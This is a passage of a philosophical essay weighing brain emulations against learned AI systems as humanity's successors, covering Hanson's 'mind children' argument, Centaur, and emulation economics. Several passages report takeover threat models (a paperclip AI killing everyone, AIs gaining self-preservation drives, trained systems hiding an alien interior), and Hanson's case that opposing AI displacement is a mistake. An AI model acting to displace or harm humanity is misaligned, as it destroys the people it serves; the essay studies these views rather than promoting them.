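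The argument from origin applies this attitude to people. We may value particular people without comparing them with possible substitutes, and an emulation comes from a particular person, while a general learned system does not. So we may prefer the emulation even to a wiser and kinder learned AI.

But Cohen's attitude can also count against emulations. An exact copy of the family table would not be the table where the conversations took place, and a copy of a loved person may be no better a substitute. Unlike the copied table, an emulation would remember the conversations. Whether that is enough depends on whether emulation preserves what matters in survival, which is disputed.

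Attachments also differ from person to person. Hanson expects copies of a few people to fill the emulation economy, and most people would have no attachment to those few.

We can test whether people care about the particular person or only about human origin by imagining an emulation of an unknown person. An emulation could normally say who it was, so suppose that the original had severe amnesia and the records of the scan are missing. Rejecting this emulation after accepting one of a named stranger would be odd, like rejecting a foundling because nobody can trace her parents. Someone who accepts it cares that it came from a human being, but not which one. Panickssery might disagree, since her example was about her own family.

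If the records were lost, nobody could check how the original had behaved, so selection could no longer be based on character. Dearnaley's rule that all copies of a person share one vote would also be hard to apply, because officials couldn't easily tell whether two emulations came from the same brain. He thinks the rule makes uploads much easier than AIs to count fairly, since each upload comes from a person society has already counted once.

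Learning more about AI wouldn't weaken the argument from origin, because we could never discover that a language model was once a human being with a family.

### Putting ourselves in its place

The argument from empathy starts with how people ordinarily understand one another:

1. People predict each other largely by imagining what they would feel and do in the other's place.
2. This works only if the other mind is organised much like their own.
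3. An emulation's mind is organised that way, while a learned system's probably isn't.

We therefore have a better chance of understanding emulations, and some reason to prefer successors we can understand.

But empathy also depends on knowing what a situation is like, and no human has ever been copied or run at a thousand times normal speed. At that speed, an emulation would experience a biological colleague's ten-second answer as lasting almost three hours. A commenter on *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* thinks pain might come to mean something different to an emulation. People have reason to treat pain as a warning of injury, but an emulation that knew it was one could regard its pain as just a realistic detail of the simulation. The commenter expects its attitudes to move further from those of its original as it gets used to being an emulation.

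An emulation could also predict us by imagining itself in our place, and a fast one would have more time to do so. The charming executive shows that even a human mind running at ordinary speed can be hard to read. Still, we could ask an emulation what its life was like and have some hope of understanding the answer.

If training gave a learned system a humanlike organisation of thought, empathy would work as well on it as on an emulation. The argument therefore favours humanlike minds, whether or not they were copied from a brain. But it would be difficult to know that we had such a system. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a system trained to predict a person to an alien actress playing a part. Predicting a person is harder than producing one plausible action, as the person's brain does, because it requires estimating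 how likely each possible action is. Training might therefore produce a system that is cleverer than the person and quite unlike them inside. Empathising with that system would tell us about the character it was playing but little about the system itself.

The post suggests making prediction easier by giving the system recordings from the person's brain. The recordings would become increasingly out of date as training went on, so the system would have to model her decisions instead of reading them from the recordings. So far this is only a sketch of a method.

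Empathy would do little to help us understand a conscious system that thought in alien ways. We might still learn to predict its behaviour by experiment, as people do with many animals without knowing what it is like to be them. That would make the successor safer to live with, but we would still have no idea what its life was like.

### One of us

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humanity. He argues that the universe has no point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. When we ask whether they are important, we ask as human beings, and they are important to us. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what else is true of them. Williams thinks "it's a human being" is a reason that needs no further support.

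Critics say that "he's white" could be defended in the same way. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves usually added false claims, such as ones about intelligence. The appeal to humanity doesn't rely on such claims. He accepts that this difference alone doesn't prove that the preference isn't a prejudice.

Pugh and colleagues explain the difficulty with a case of people drowning beside a pier. You may save your brother instead of two strangers, but you may not save one person instead of two because he shares your race. Partiality therefore seems justified only when the attachment behind it is valuable in some way. They conclude that even a defensible partiality for humanity could at most set limits on human enhancement. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against the philosopher Peter Singer and Savulescu, one of Pugh's coauthors. It answers, among other complaints,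 the charge that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

Even if Williams is right, his argument may not support accepting emulations. By "us" he means the human species, and an emulation has no living body and no place in the species' biological line of descent. Anyone who wants loyalty to cover emulations has to explain why they count as "us". If the answer is that they have our values, our way of thinking or an origin among us, loyalty adds nothing to the other arguments.

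A defender could reply that groups often accept new members without a fixed rule for who belongs. Families adopt children and countries naturalise immigrants. An emulation would remember growing up as one of us, and her friends might always treat her that way. But people could come to accept a learned system in the same way after living with it long enough, so this kind of loyalty isn't a permanent reason to reject learned AI.

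Williams also thinks it matters that almost nobody can challenge the human preference. Animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so people will always have to act as their trustees. But a learned system could ask why people were rejecting it. If it was conscious and understood the answer, people would find it much harder to defend "you aren't one of us" to the system than to defend favoring humans over cattle to each other.

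Another reason for loyalty comes from Cohen, who would not want to eliminate all our bad features, possibly not even envy, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish. A faithful emulation keeps all these features, unlike a learned system designed to be free of envy. But Cohen wanted to preserve human beings as they now exist, so his view also gives biological people a reason not to let emulations replace them.

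In a comment on *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, Dearnaley offers a practical basis for loyalty. He argues that our moral instincts evolved among beings who could become allies, and that most emulations would return good treatment. A basic language model playing a human character can return it only within the span of text it can process at once. He adds that the benefit disappears once an emulation becomes vastly more intelligent than we are. This basis for loyalty would therefore fail for a successor that had enhanced itself that far, at a time when we had come to depend on it.

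### Which reasons better evidence could remove

The table shows whether each reason, taken alone, would support accepting each imagined successor.

| Reason | Learned system with verified human values | Emulation of an unidentifiable person | Learned system with humanlike thought | Conscious learned system with alien thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values | yes | perhaps, but nobody can check the original's character | not without knowing its values | no |
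| Consciousness | not without further evidence | yes, if functionalism is true | probably, if functionalism is true | yes |
| Origin | no | yes, but not as anyone's relative | no | no |
| Empathy | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Loyalty | depends on who counts as "us" | depends on who counts as "us" | depends on who counts as "us" | probably not |

Better evidence about learned systems could remove the reasons based on values and consciousness. Empathy would remain a reason to prefer humanlike minds, but not to prefer an emulation to a trained mind that works the same way. The argument from origin favours emulations over every general learned system. The argument from loyalty does too, but only for people who count emulations as "us" but not trained minds, however similar those are.

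Concerns about values and consciousness depend on uncertainty, but they can still be good reasons to prefer a carefully chosen emulation. They would probably be the strongest reasons if people had to choose a successor tomorrow, though they couldn't justify rejecting learned systems forever.

### Barnett's charge of species partiality

Favouring some beings because of their origin, or out of loyalty to them, is a form of partiality, since others may be equally good. Matthew Barnett thinks that people who want to delay AI usually rely on such partiality, even when they present their case as utilitarian. He argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that an asteroid impact could end all civilisation, whereas AIs that displaced humanity might build one of their own. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally should ask how good that civilisation would be. Barnett suspected that most people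 cared instead about preserving the human species as a genetic category.

A commenter pointed out that many people concerned with the long-term future expect emulated humans to populate it. Emulations don't continue humanity's genetic line, so these people must want to preserve something else. Barnett agreed about the genes but replied that people who value simulated humans and not AIs in general are still favouring a species, in a slightly wider sense that includes digital copies of evolved beings. An impartial utilitarian would not consider that difference morally important.

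One answer is that an impartial utilitarian can prefer emulations because of the evidence about consciousness. In his earlier post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett himself says that consciousness is what matters under hedonistic utilitarianism, which values pleasure and the absence of suffering. Let *p* be the probability that a kind of successor is conscious and *w* the well-being it would have if it were. Its expected value is then

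*p* × *w*

Someone who puts *p* at 0.9 for emulations and 0.3 for learned systems should prefer emulations unless learned systems would have more than three times as much well-being. This calculation doesn't depend on partiality for any species. But Barnett had already allowed that a utilitarian could argue for delay on these grounds, and complained that people rarely did. The argument also won't persuade utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences and think a system can have preferences without being conscious.

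Another answer is that "species" is the wrong word for what people favour. Someone who would reject a tyrant's emulation but accept a kind learned system with a humanlike mind isn't choosing by species, even in Barnett's wider sense. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggested that the kind of beings we create may matter much more than how many there are. He cares about the preferences he would endorse after reflection, and thinks other people who reflect might reach similar ones. A faithful emulation of a thoughtful person would have the same chance as that person of reaching them, but nobody knows where an AI's reflection would lead.

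Barnett suggests testing such appeals to human values by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether the argument starts to sound arbitrary. It does, but partly because North Americans share most of their deepest concerns with everyone else. The difference between people and an AI might be far greater.

People who prefer emulations for their origin, or out of loyalty, can also accept the charge of partiality and deny that it is a criticism. Barnett says he isn't claiming that utilitarianism is superior to other moral views, and agrees that it too is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint. So his reply shows only that these people are not impartial utilitarians, which is also true of most parents. Williams would add that there is no neutral standpoint from which to correct their partiality.

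Finally, people could appeal to what they want now. A commenter compared humanity to a couple choosing between having a baby and getting a robot. Neither exists yet, so neither suffers if the couple chooses the other, and the couple's wish for a baby is reason enough to have one. Another commenter objected that if either choice will create beings with preferences, we also have to ask which beings would have more of their preferences frustrated. The comparison also supports emulations only if people want them, and in the 2023 American survey most respondents opposed uploading.

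## The argument that learned AI systems are descendants too

Some futurists consider learned AI systems to be humanity's descendants already, though people who prefer emulations usually assume they are outsiders. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the futurists' idea its name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and he regarded them as humanity's children because they would inherit its culture, though not its DNA. He thought machines would take over from our genes, and compared this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as self-copying clay crystals and that carbon molecules later took over from them.

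He also imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, so the future he imagined included emulations as well as robots built from scratch. People still connect his phrase with uploading. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley where the guests all worked in AI. The host reportedly told them that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction, and that they could upload their minds instead.

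### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson turned Moravec's idea into an explicit argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). It has five steps:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of her code for her own behaviour and her descendants' behaviour.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
3. People are building AIs to express and value that culture, including laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
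4. AIs will therefore carry our genes, which makes them literally our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones.

Hanson concludes that anyone who wants to fight AIs because they are strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

None of these steps depends on how an AI thinks. Learned systems and emulations both count as descendants because they carry human culture. An emulation might be a closer relative because it thinks more like us, but if Hanson is right, thinking differently isn't enough to make learned AI a mere replacement.

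Hanson supports the argument with an analogy to space settlement. If people on Earth refused to let anyone settle in space, for fear that the settlers would one day outnumber and kill them, he thinks they would be making a mistake, because no space people exist yet to be rivals, and those who come to exist will be our descendants. He sees AIs as descendants too, who will spread through the range of possible minds as settlers would spread through space.

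Hanson allows that hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception covers almost everyone. Biological children can't copy themselves or think a thousand times faster, so any family that cares about its own biological line has the motive he concedes. The settlers in the analogy would also have human minds when they left, which learned AI systems may never have, so emulations fit the analogy much better.

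### Pebbles, novels and companies

Hanson's definition of "genes" seems to give us a great many descendants, and he accepts this. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says he uses the word literally, as a technical term in the general theory of natural selection, of which evolution by DNA is a special case. Roughly, a thing's descendants are later things that resemble it because it caused them to, and that tend to produce more of their kind. A person's descendants then include her own later self, people who copy her habits, the novels of writers she influenced, and even the pebbles that roll when she kicks another pebble into them.

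Hanson avoids absurd results by ranking descendants. The pebbles share almost nothing with the person who kicked them, and they soon stop. A computer virus that makes exact copies of itself will probably die out, while one that can vary its copies might last longer. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that:

- inherit more of your features;
- most need your support;
- do least harm to your other descendants;
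- are likely to reproduce and spread widely in many different circumstances.

A company could also be a descendant on this definition, if its former employees founded others that worked like it. The case would be unclear, because companies often grow by absorbing one another. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum post by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, makes a similar point about empires, which conquer their neighbours without clearly reproducing. Boudry treats empires and computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection.

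If pebbles can be descendants, we learn very little about how to treat AIs by calling them descendants. Hanson's ranking matters far more, and it gives opponents of AI some support. If a learned system threatened our biological children, the harm would count against indulging it, and the same is true of a hostile emulation.

The third step, that AIs carry our culture, depends on AIs copying us. A reader of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) quotes Boudry, who compares current AI systems to domesticated animals because people still decide which systems to develop and release. Breeders made dogs friendly by choosing which ones could mate, so dogs didn't copy their friendliness from people. Language models, however, learn by imitating what people have written, so Hanson can say that they inherit something from us.

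In *The Selfish Machine*, an academic paper with the same title as the post, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use this to answer the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who fears that natural selection will give AIs drives for self-preservation and dominance. Human control over which systems get built makes such drives less likely. That control also means AIs don't yet form a lineage that can continue without us, so by Hanson's own ranking they are less valuable descendants than they might become.

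### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, who blogs about *memes* (ideas and habits that spread by imitation), objects in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance by classing memes as genes. Machines will probably inherit our memes, but they won't inherit our DNA unless people work hard to preserve the information in it. Anyone who calls AIs our descendants therefore has to say which kind of inheritance they mean. Tyler adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants, and he expects our DNA to get priority over those bacteria in any serious conflict. He thinks people who resist AI are objecting to competition from another lineage, not making an evolutionary mistake.

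Hanson could reply that gut bacteria rank low because they inherit few of our features. But Tyler's distinction exposes a gap between the last two steps of the argument. AIs may be our descendants in the cultural sense, while the best evidence that natural selection favours devoted parents concerns genetic offspring. A rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton shows why this matters. A gene that makes its carrier help another creature tends to spread when

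*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness of the two creatures, *b* is the benefit to the one that gets help and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between parent and child *r* is ½, so a sacrifice pays if it benefits the child more than twice as much as it costs the parent. An AI has no DNA, so *r* is 0 and no benefit is large enough.

One could adapt the rule to culture by letting *r* stand for the chance that the beneficiary picks up the helper's habit of helping. An AI trained on human writing might then have a high *r*. A culture of indulging AIs could spread through the AIs themselves, though the people who practised it, and their children, might gain nothing.

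Tyler's account of falling birth rates is an example of cultural and genetic descent in conflict. He argues that memes and genes compete for limited resources, so the effort people put into learning and spreading ideas is not available for raising children. People once got many of their ideas from relatives, but now they get most of them elsewhere, and those ideas can thrive even if the people who hold them have no children. Tyler thinks this competition explains most of the fall in fertility in Western countries. Even if it explains only part of the fall, a culture can evidently flourish while its members leave fewer biological descendants.

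Emulations gain nothing from Tyler's objection, since they have no place in the genetic line either.

### Evolution as a reason

Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of people favouring their own generation over future ones. But selection is a process by which some traits become more common than others, so it can't approve of anything. People who use contraception often act against what selection favours, and they may have excellent reasons. One reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* complained that Hanson never explains why we should care about having AI descendants. People care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and calling machines descendants doesn't extend that concern to them.

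Hanson makes a better argument in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, where he uses the evolutionary origin of our hostility to AI as a reason to doubt it, rather than treating evolution as an authority. He thinks evolution made us partial to our own side against particular kinds of rival group, and that we over-generalise from those cases to anything that feels very different. AI feels about as different as anything could. But he sees AI as an expansion into new territory, where the evolutionary pressure behind the original instinct shouldn't apply, so he thinks we shouldn't trust the feeling.

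The instinct to indulge descendants is open to the same doubt, since it too evolved in other circumstances and favours our own side. If we discount our fear of AIs because of where it came from, we should discount any parental warmth towards them too. We would then have to judge AIs by what they are like and what they would do.

Many people who worry about AI believe they already judge it that way. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint against them. They fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to want things that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, and infers that the fear is arbitrary loyalty to one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the crucial claim is that these expectations are wrong, because if AIs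 really are more dangerous, people can fear them more without being prejudiced.

Hanson later made the same complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, they argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, so it will probably want something strange and kill us to get it. Hanson objects that, by this reasoning, we would have to condemn any descendants changed by training or selection, including biological ones. Some people replied that AIs would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He answered that the pace of change should be measured against the events the creatures live through, and that culture makes humans pliable too.

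He is right that it is inconsistent to dread change in AIs and ignore it in people. But someone can consistently apply one standard to both and refuse to welcome successors that kill and feel no joy, whether they are AIs or our own great-grandchildren.

### Alexander's two futures

Scott Alexander takes roughly this approach in *Should The Future Be Human?*, which contrasts two futures run by AIs. In the optimistic one, the AIs have recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully with humans for a while, then settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. They have political squabbles, discuss philosophy and make art that we might not understand. In the pessimistic one, a machine kills everyone. Its only goal is to make paperclips, it isn't conscious, and it does science only to make them more efficiently. It destroys all records of human history to use their atoms.

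Humans built the AIs in both stories, so descent can't be what makes one future welcome and the other terrible. The paperclip machine would be a poor descendant by Hanson's ranking too, because it inherits little from us and kills our other descendants. Alexander's standard is a test of whether successors would be good, but peaceful visitors from another star with no connection to humanity could also meet it, so it doesn't settle whether successors are ours.

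Hanson expects a successor's origin to affect its traits. He predicts in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that our AIs will differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as we differ from the aliens who built them. If so, descent would still matter indirectly, as evidence of a successor's likely traits.

Here is how a faithful emulation and a language model compare on the traits that Alexander mentions.

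| Trait | Faithful emulation, just after the scan | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | likely if functionalism is true | disputed even among functionalists |
| Individuality | yes, if technicians scan many people | unclear, since millions of instances share one model |
| Art and curiosity | whatever the original had | produces art, perhaps without any drive to |
| Taking over without force | depends on the person | depends on the training |

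Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious, but fears that only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness. Specialists are still divided. *Could AI become conscious?* (Mitchell, 2026) discusses a Nature article by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who consider consciousness "extraordinarily unlikely" in AI that runs on today's kind of digital hardware. Mitchell agrees that we have no good reason to think current systems are conscious, but thinks the claim about future ones is a stretch. Seth, Block and Tononi's doubts would apply to emulations too.

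Art may be the trait that learned systems are most likely to lack or lose. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics, but Alexander suspects that people make art largely to impress one another, and that music is a by-product of how human brains are built. Training for a single narrow goal could remove both the urge to impress and the feeling for music. A language model that can write songs may have learned what songs are like without acquiring whatever makes people sing.

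### Centaur and its critics

Hanson expects early AIs to share many of our values, habits and styles of thought, because people will build them to fill human jobs and to be comfortable to work with. Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, offers some evidence about how much of human thinking a learned system can acquire.

The team gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. The tasks included gambles, memory tests and games in which players had to discover which option paid best. The researchers wrote out every session as text, then further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

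Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data the team had held back, and did so better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the tasks changed, such as when a cover story featured magic carpets instead of spaceships, or when a game had three options instead of the two in the training data. After the extra training, the model's internal activity also matched brain scans of people doing experimental tasks more closely, although the training had included no brain data.

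A learned system can pick up the patterns in human choices and predict them without choosing as a person would. Suppose that 70 per cent of players give up on a slot machine after two losses in a row. A player might leave because she is annoyed, while a model might predict the 70 per cent simply because it has learned how often people leave at that point. To tell the two processes apart, experimenters would have to interfere with them, for example by making the player do mental arithmetic so that she paid less attention to her annoyance. The model would reproduce the effect only if it had also learned how distracted people behave. Centaur's predictions therefore make it a good simulation of people's choices, but they can't show that it emulates the people who made them.

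Critics soon found cases in which Centaur behaved unlike a person. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated 256. It also produced reaction times of one millisecond, far faster than human nerves allow. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University changed the instructions, and in one version they told the model to choose a particular option. It often still gave the answers that people had given under the original instructions. This suggests that some of its success came from statistical cues in the data rather than from understanding the task.

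The match with brain scans is better evidence of shared processes than the predicted choices are, but it is still weak. The brain and the model respond to the same task, so some of their activity would vary together even if they handled the task differently. Binz and his colleagues also had the more practical aim of helping psychologists find better theories. For that, Centaur only needs to show which human choices existing theories fail to predict.

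Its results also contrast with those of Peng, Gui and colleagues, who built digital twins from individuals' survey answers. The twins captured little of what distinguished one person from another. The studies used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that learned systems pick up what people have in common more easily than what is particular to each person.

Inherited traits might not last, either. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could have foreseen that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and use contraception. In the comments on Hanson's post about their book, Falk Lieder argued that such tastes were predictable, because evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things and people later invented products that set those detectors off. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning wouldn't have helped anyone predict poetry, chess or monasticism.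 If he is right, an AI that starts out with human culture could end up with interests as far from ours as monasticism is from the reproduction that evolution selected for.

### What only an emulation would inherit

By Hanson's cultural measure, a learned system might inherit more than an emulation does. A large language model has absorbed something from thousands of occupations and many languages. An emulation of a dentist from Cardiff would know dentistry, English, perhaps some Welsh, and whatever else she had learned. Only a large and varied population of emulations would carry as much of human culture as one model does.

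But the dentist also has skills and memories she never put into words, such as how a tooth feels through a probe when it is about to crack. Only an emulation would have these, as with the diarist's unrecorded memories.

| What might be inherited | General learned system | Faithful emulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded knowledge, languages and art | from millions of people | what one person learned |
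| Typical human choices | as patterns to predict | with the processes that produce them |
| Unrecorded skills and memories | only through other people's descriptions | the original's own |
| Human organisation of thought | not established | yes |

Hanson is right that learned systems inherit something from us, but the inheritance is more like a pupil's from a teacher than a daughter's from her mother. People who mainly want law, music and jokes to continue have some reason to regard such systems as heirs, provided the systems continue these practices. Anyone who wants minds like their own to continue would need an emulation, or a learned system that researchers had shown to think as people do.

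## How competition selects among copies

Competition could make a society of emulations very unlike humanity even if nobody edited the emulations, because it would determine which people were copied most. Similarly, Olympic rowers are all human, but studying only them would not show what people in general are like.

### How copying drives down wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts with an emulated contract lawyer. She has no special wish for more people like herself, but someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

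An emulated contract lawyer has a reason to make another copy of herself as long as the work pays more than the lowest wage she will accept, and so does each copy. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse to do this, a few willing ones could supply the whole market, because copies need no childhood or law school. The wage then falls almost to the lowest that any of them will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their work, and a large share of those still practising are copies of one woman.

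Over the last few centuries, wealth per person has risen even as the population grew. Hanson expects economic growth to keep outpacing ordinary births, since people can only raise children so fast. With emulations, factories could produce workers as quickly as they produced hardware.

Hanson told Gizmodo what would be left of the wage for each type of job. In symbols,

wage = *H* + *T* ÷ *n* + *E*

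where *H* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, *T* is the cost of training one for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *E* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of work. If training a surgeon cost $500,000 and a million copies shared the expense, it would add 50 cents to what each copy had to earn over its career. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts that almost all wages will be within about four times the hardware cost once a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have found a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds. The lawyer's case works without any adjustments.

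Talented workers would no longer command high wages, because the best worker would be as easy to copy as any other. A passage from the book, reprinted by Econlib, draws the odd conclusion that firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost more. The passage assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

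Hanson expects emulated workers to barely afford to exist while working half or more of their waking hours. He doesn't expect them to be hungry or cold, because comfortable virtual surroundings are cheap. In 1994 he argued that this poverty isn't bad from their own point of view, because they chose to have many poorer copies instead of one richer self, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. He may be right that they would say this, but people who would have chosen differently leave few copies, so the contentment of those who remain is weak evidence that the change was good.

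### Who would be copied

Hanson describes two points at which wages might stop falling. One is a limit of values, where almost no capable emulation thinks it worth making a copy to work for such low pay. The other is subsistence, where a further cut would reduce a copy's output below even its reduced costs. Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, so if typical values stayed as they are, wages would reach the limit of values first.

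As wages fell, only people who still found life worthwhile at the lower pay would keep making copies, so the population's typical values would shift even if no individual's values changed. Hanson expects that the values of the few early emulations with the most extreme values would soon dominate. Lenders would speed up this shift by seeking out such people as the safest borrowers.

In Hanson's view, selection favours whoever earns the highest long-term return for their whole line of copies, including returns on new skills and on whatever leisure keeps them productive. People who copied themselves simply because they liked the company would become numerous for a while and then run out of money. Selection also works against spending on frills. It works against having children too, because a child takes years to become useful, while a trained adult can be copied at once. Hanson thinks the desire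 for children may be the hardest desire to change.

Hanson's estimates of how many people would supply these copies have varied. In the 1994 article, he suggests that the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job if scanning were very expensive or early emulations ran very fast. In a 2010 passage quoted in the blog post *The next step in evolution?*, investors make trillions of copies of "dozens" of people. He said a few hundred in an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, and his estimate in the book is a thousand, or about one in eight million of the people alive today.

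The book's introduction describes the people chosen as workaholics with the ability of Olympic medallists, billionaires or heads of state. They are more conscientious, agreeable and religious than people today, less neurotic, and less averse to death. Hanson expects almost all their psychological traits to stay near the human range, and he told Horgan that they would keep mostly the same desires as humans, even ones that no longer served a purpose. So each mind would think much as we do, but the population would lack most of humanity's variety.

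Some pressures favor variety. A large family of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, because its members think alike. Hanson expects someone with a million copies to try hard to be different from the rest, and claims that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart. But even if copies of the same few people differed a good deal in their tastes and opinions, they might not make up for the absence of the kinds of people nobody had copied.

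### A 5 per cent advantage

Selection can begin with a very rare type. Suppose that one emulation in a million belongs to a type that makes 5 per cent more copies than the rest in every round, perhaps because it tolerates slightly longer hours. The type's odds, meaning the ratio of its members to all other emulations, start at 1 to 999,999.

If the others multiply by *g* in a round, the type multiplies by 1.05 × *g*. Dividing one by the other cancels *g*, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.05 each round, however fast the whole population is growing. After *n* rounds,

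odds = 1.05ⁿ ÷ 999,999

The type makes up half the population when its odds reach 1, which requires 1.05ⁿ = 999,999. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(999,999) ÷ ln(1.05) ≈ 13.816 ÷ 0.04879 ≈ 283.2

The type therefore passes half in round 284, after about five and a half years at one round a week.

| Rounds | Years at one round a week | Type's share of the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
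| 100 | 1.9 | 0.013% |
| 200 | 3.8 | 1.7% |
| 284 | 5.5 | 51% |
| 378 | 7.3 | 99% |

For most of this time the change would be easy to overlook. After almost four years the type would still be less than a fiftieth of the population, but less than four years later it would make up nearly all of it. With an advantage of only 1 per cent, the change would be much slower, and the type would need 1,389 rounds, or nearly 27 years, to pass half the population.

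The calculation assumes that copies inherit the trait exactly, that the advantage stays constant, and that nothing, including the law, limits copying. The constant advantage is the most doubtful assumption. If employers valued variety, each additional copy of a common type would be worth less to them, and the type might settle at a tenth of the population instead of taking over. Even if a shortage of hardware kept the total number of emulations constant, the type would still gain at the others' expense as long as it kept winning 5 per cent more of the available places.

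### Shulman's superorganisms

A willingness to be deleted could bring a much larger advantage than 5 per cent. Suppose an emulation works for eight hours a day at three quarters of its best, and sleeps or relaxes for the other sixteen. It does the equivalent of six good hours of work in 24 hours of hardware time. If its operators instead saved it at its freshest, ran a copy for an hour, deleted that copy and started another, they would get 24 good hours, or four times as much.

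Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs". He puts the saving at a factor of two or three, because he expects ems to work about twelve hours a day anyway. He also notes that whatever a spur learns from its task is lost. He thinks most ems would be spurs at any one time.

Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour what he called *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could supply fresh workers for every short task. It could also experiment by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest to free their hardware. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion.

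The members of a superorganism would also be easier to trust. An employer can't be sure how a new recruit will behave, but a saved emulation has the same loyalties every time someone starts it. Testers could put copies through staged situations and examine their software, and what they learned would apply to every later copy of that saved state. Experience might gradually change a copy's loyalties, so each copy would agree to be deleted before this could happen. Large numbers of copies could then cooperate without contracts or courts. For instance, a firm that had trained an unusually good worker would ordinarily need the law to stop her from making unlicensed copies of herself, but members of a superorganism would refrain without legal enforcement.

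Some people might accept deletion because they think, as Parfit did, that what matters in survival continues in another copy. Others might accept it as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country, especially if other copies could take up their projects and commitments. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to encourage self-sacrifice among them. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, she won't want B to put itself ahead of C.

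When wages are barely enough to pay for hardware, a modest gain in productivity lets one group outbid another for the hardware they need to exist. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

He thinks this would be dangerous. A ruler could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of one loyal person, and replace each copy before it developed doubts. Superorganisms might also start wars that other societies would avoid. If a first strike would win the war but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers, people who feared for their own lives would be appalled. A superorganism could replace the dead on captured hardware and regard the loss as routine.

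The same abilities could help rival powers to keep agreements. Shulman imagines a treaty enforced by joint inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side. The inspectors could search anywhere without carrying secrets home, because the operators would regularly return them to an earlier saved state. Such agreements might eventually bring competition under control, before it forced emulations to accept risky changes to their minds. But selection might give the emulations quite inhuman values before they reached such an agreement. Shulman suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully for benevolence.

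Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch, and it may make trusting the copies look too easy. Copies of one saved state share its faults as well as its loyalties. If the tests missed a grudge, or an argument that would turn one copy against its ruler, every copy in the police force would have the same weakness.

### Indifference to deletion

Someone who treats deletion as trivial may not still think as we do. In the 1994 article, Hanson compares the end of a copy to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since only the experiences since the copy was made are lost. In his book, ems deciding whether to end a spur ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?"

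A drinker who forgets an evening still wakes up the next morning, but a spur, a copy made for a short task, ends when the task is done, and the emulation that carries on never did that work. Whether this difference matters depends on the disputed questions about identity discussed earlier. Many people already hold views that imply it matters little, so ordinary human minds can believe that a copy's end isn't death.

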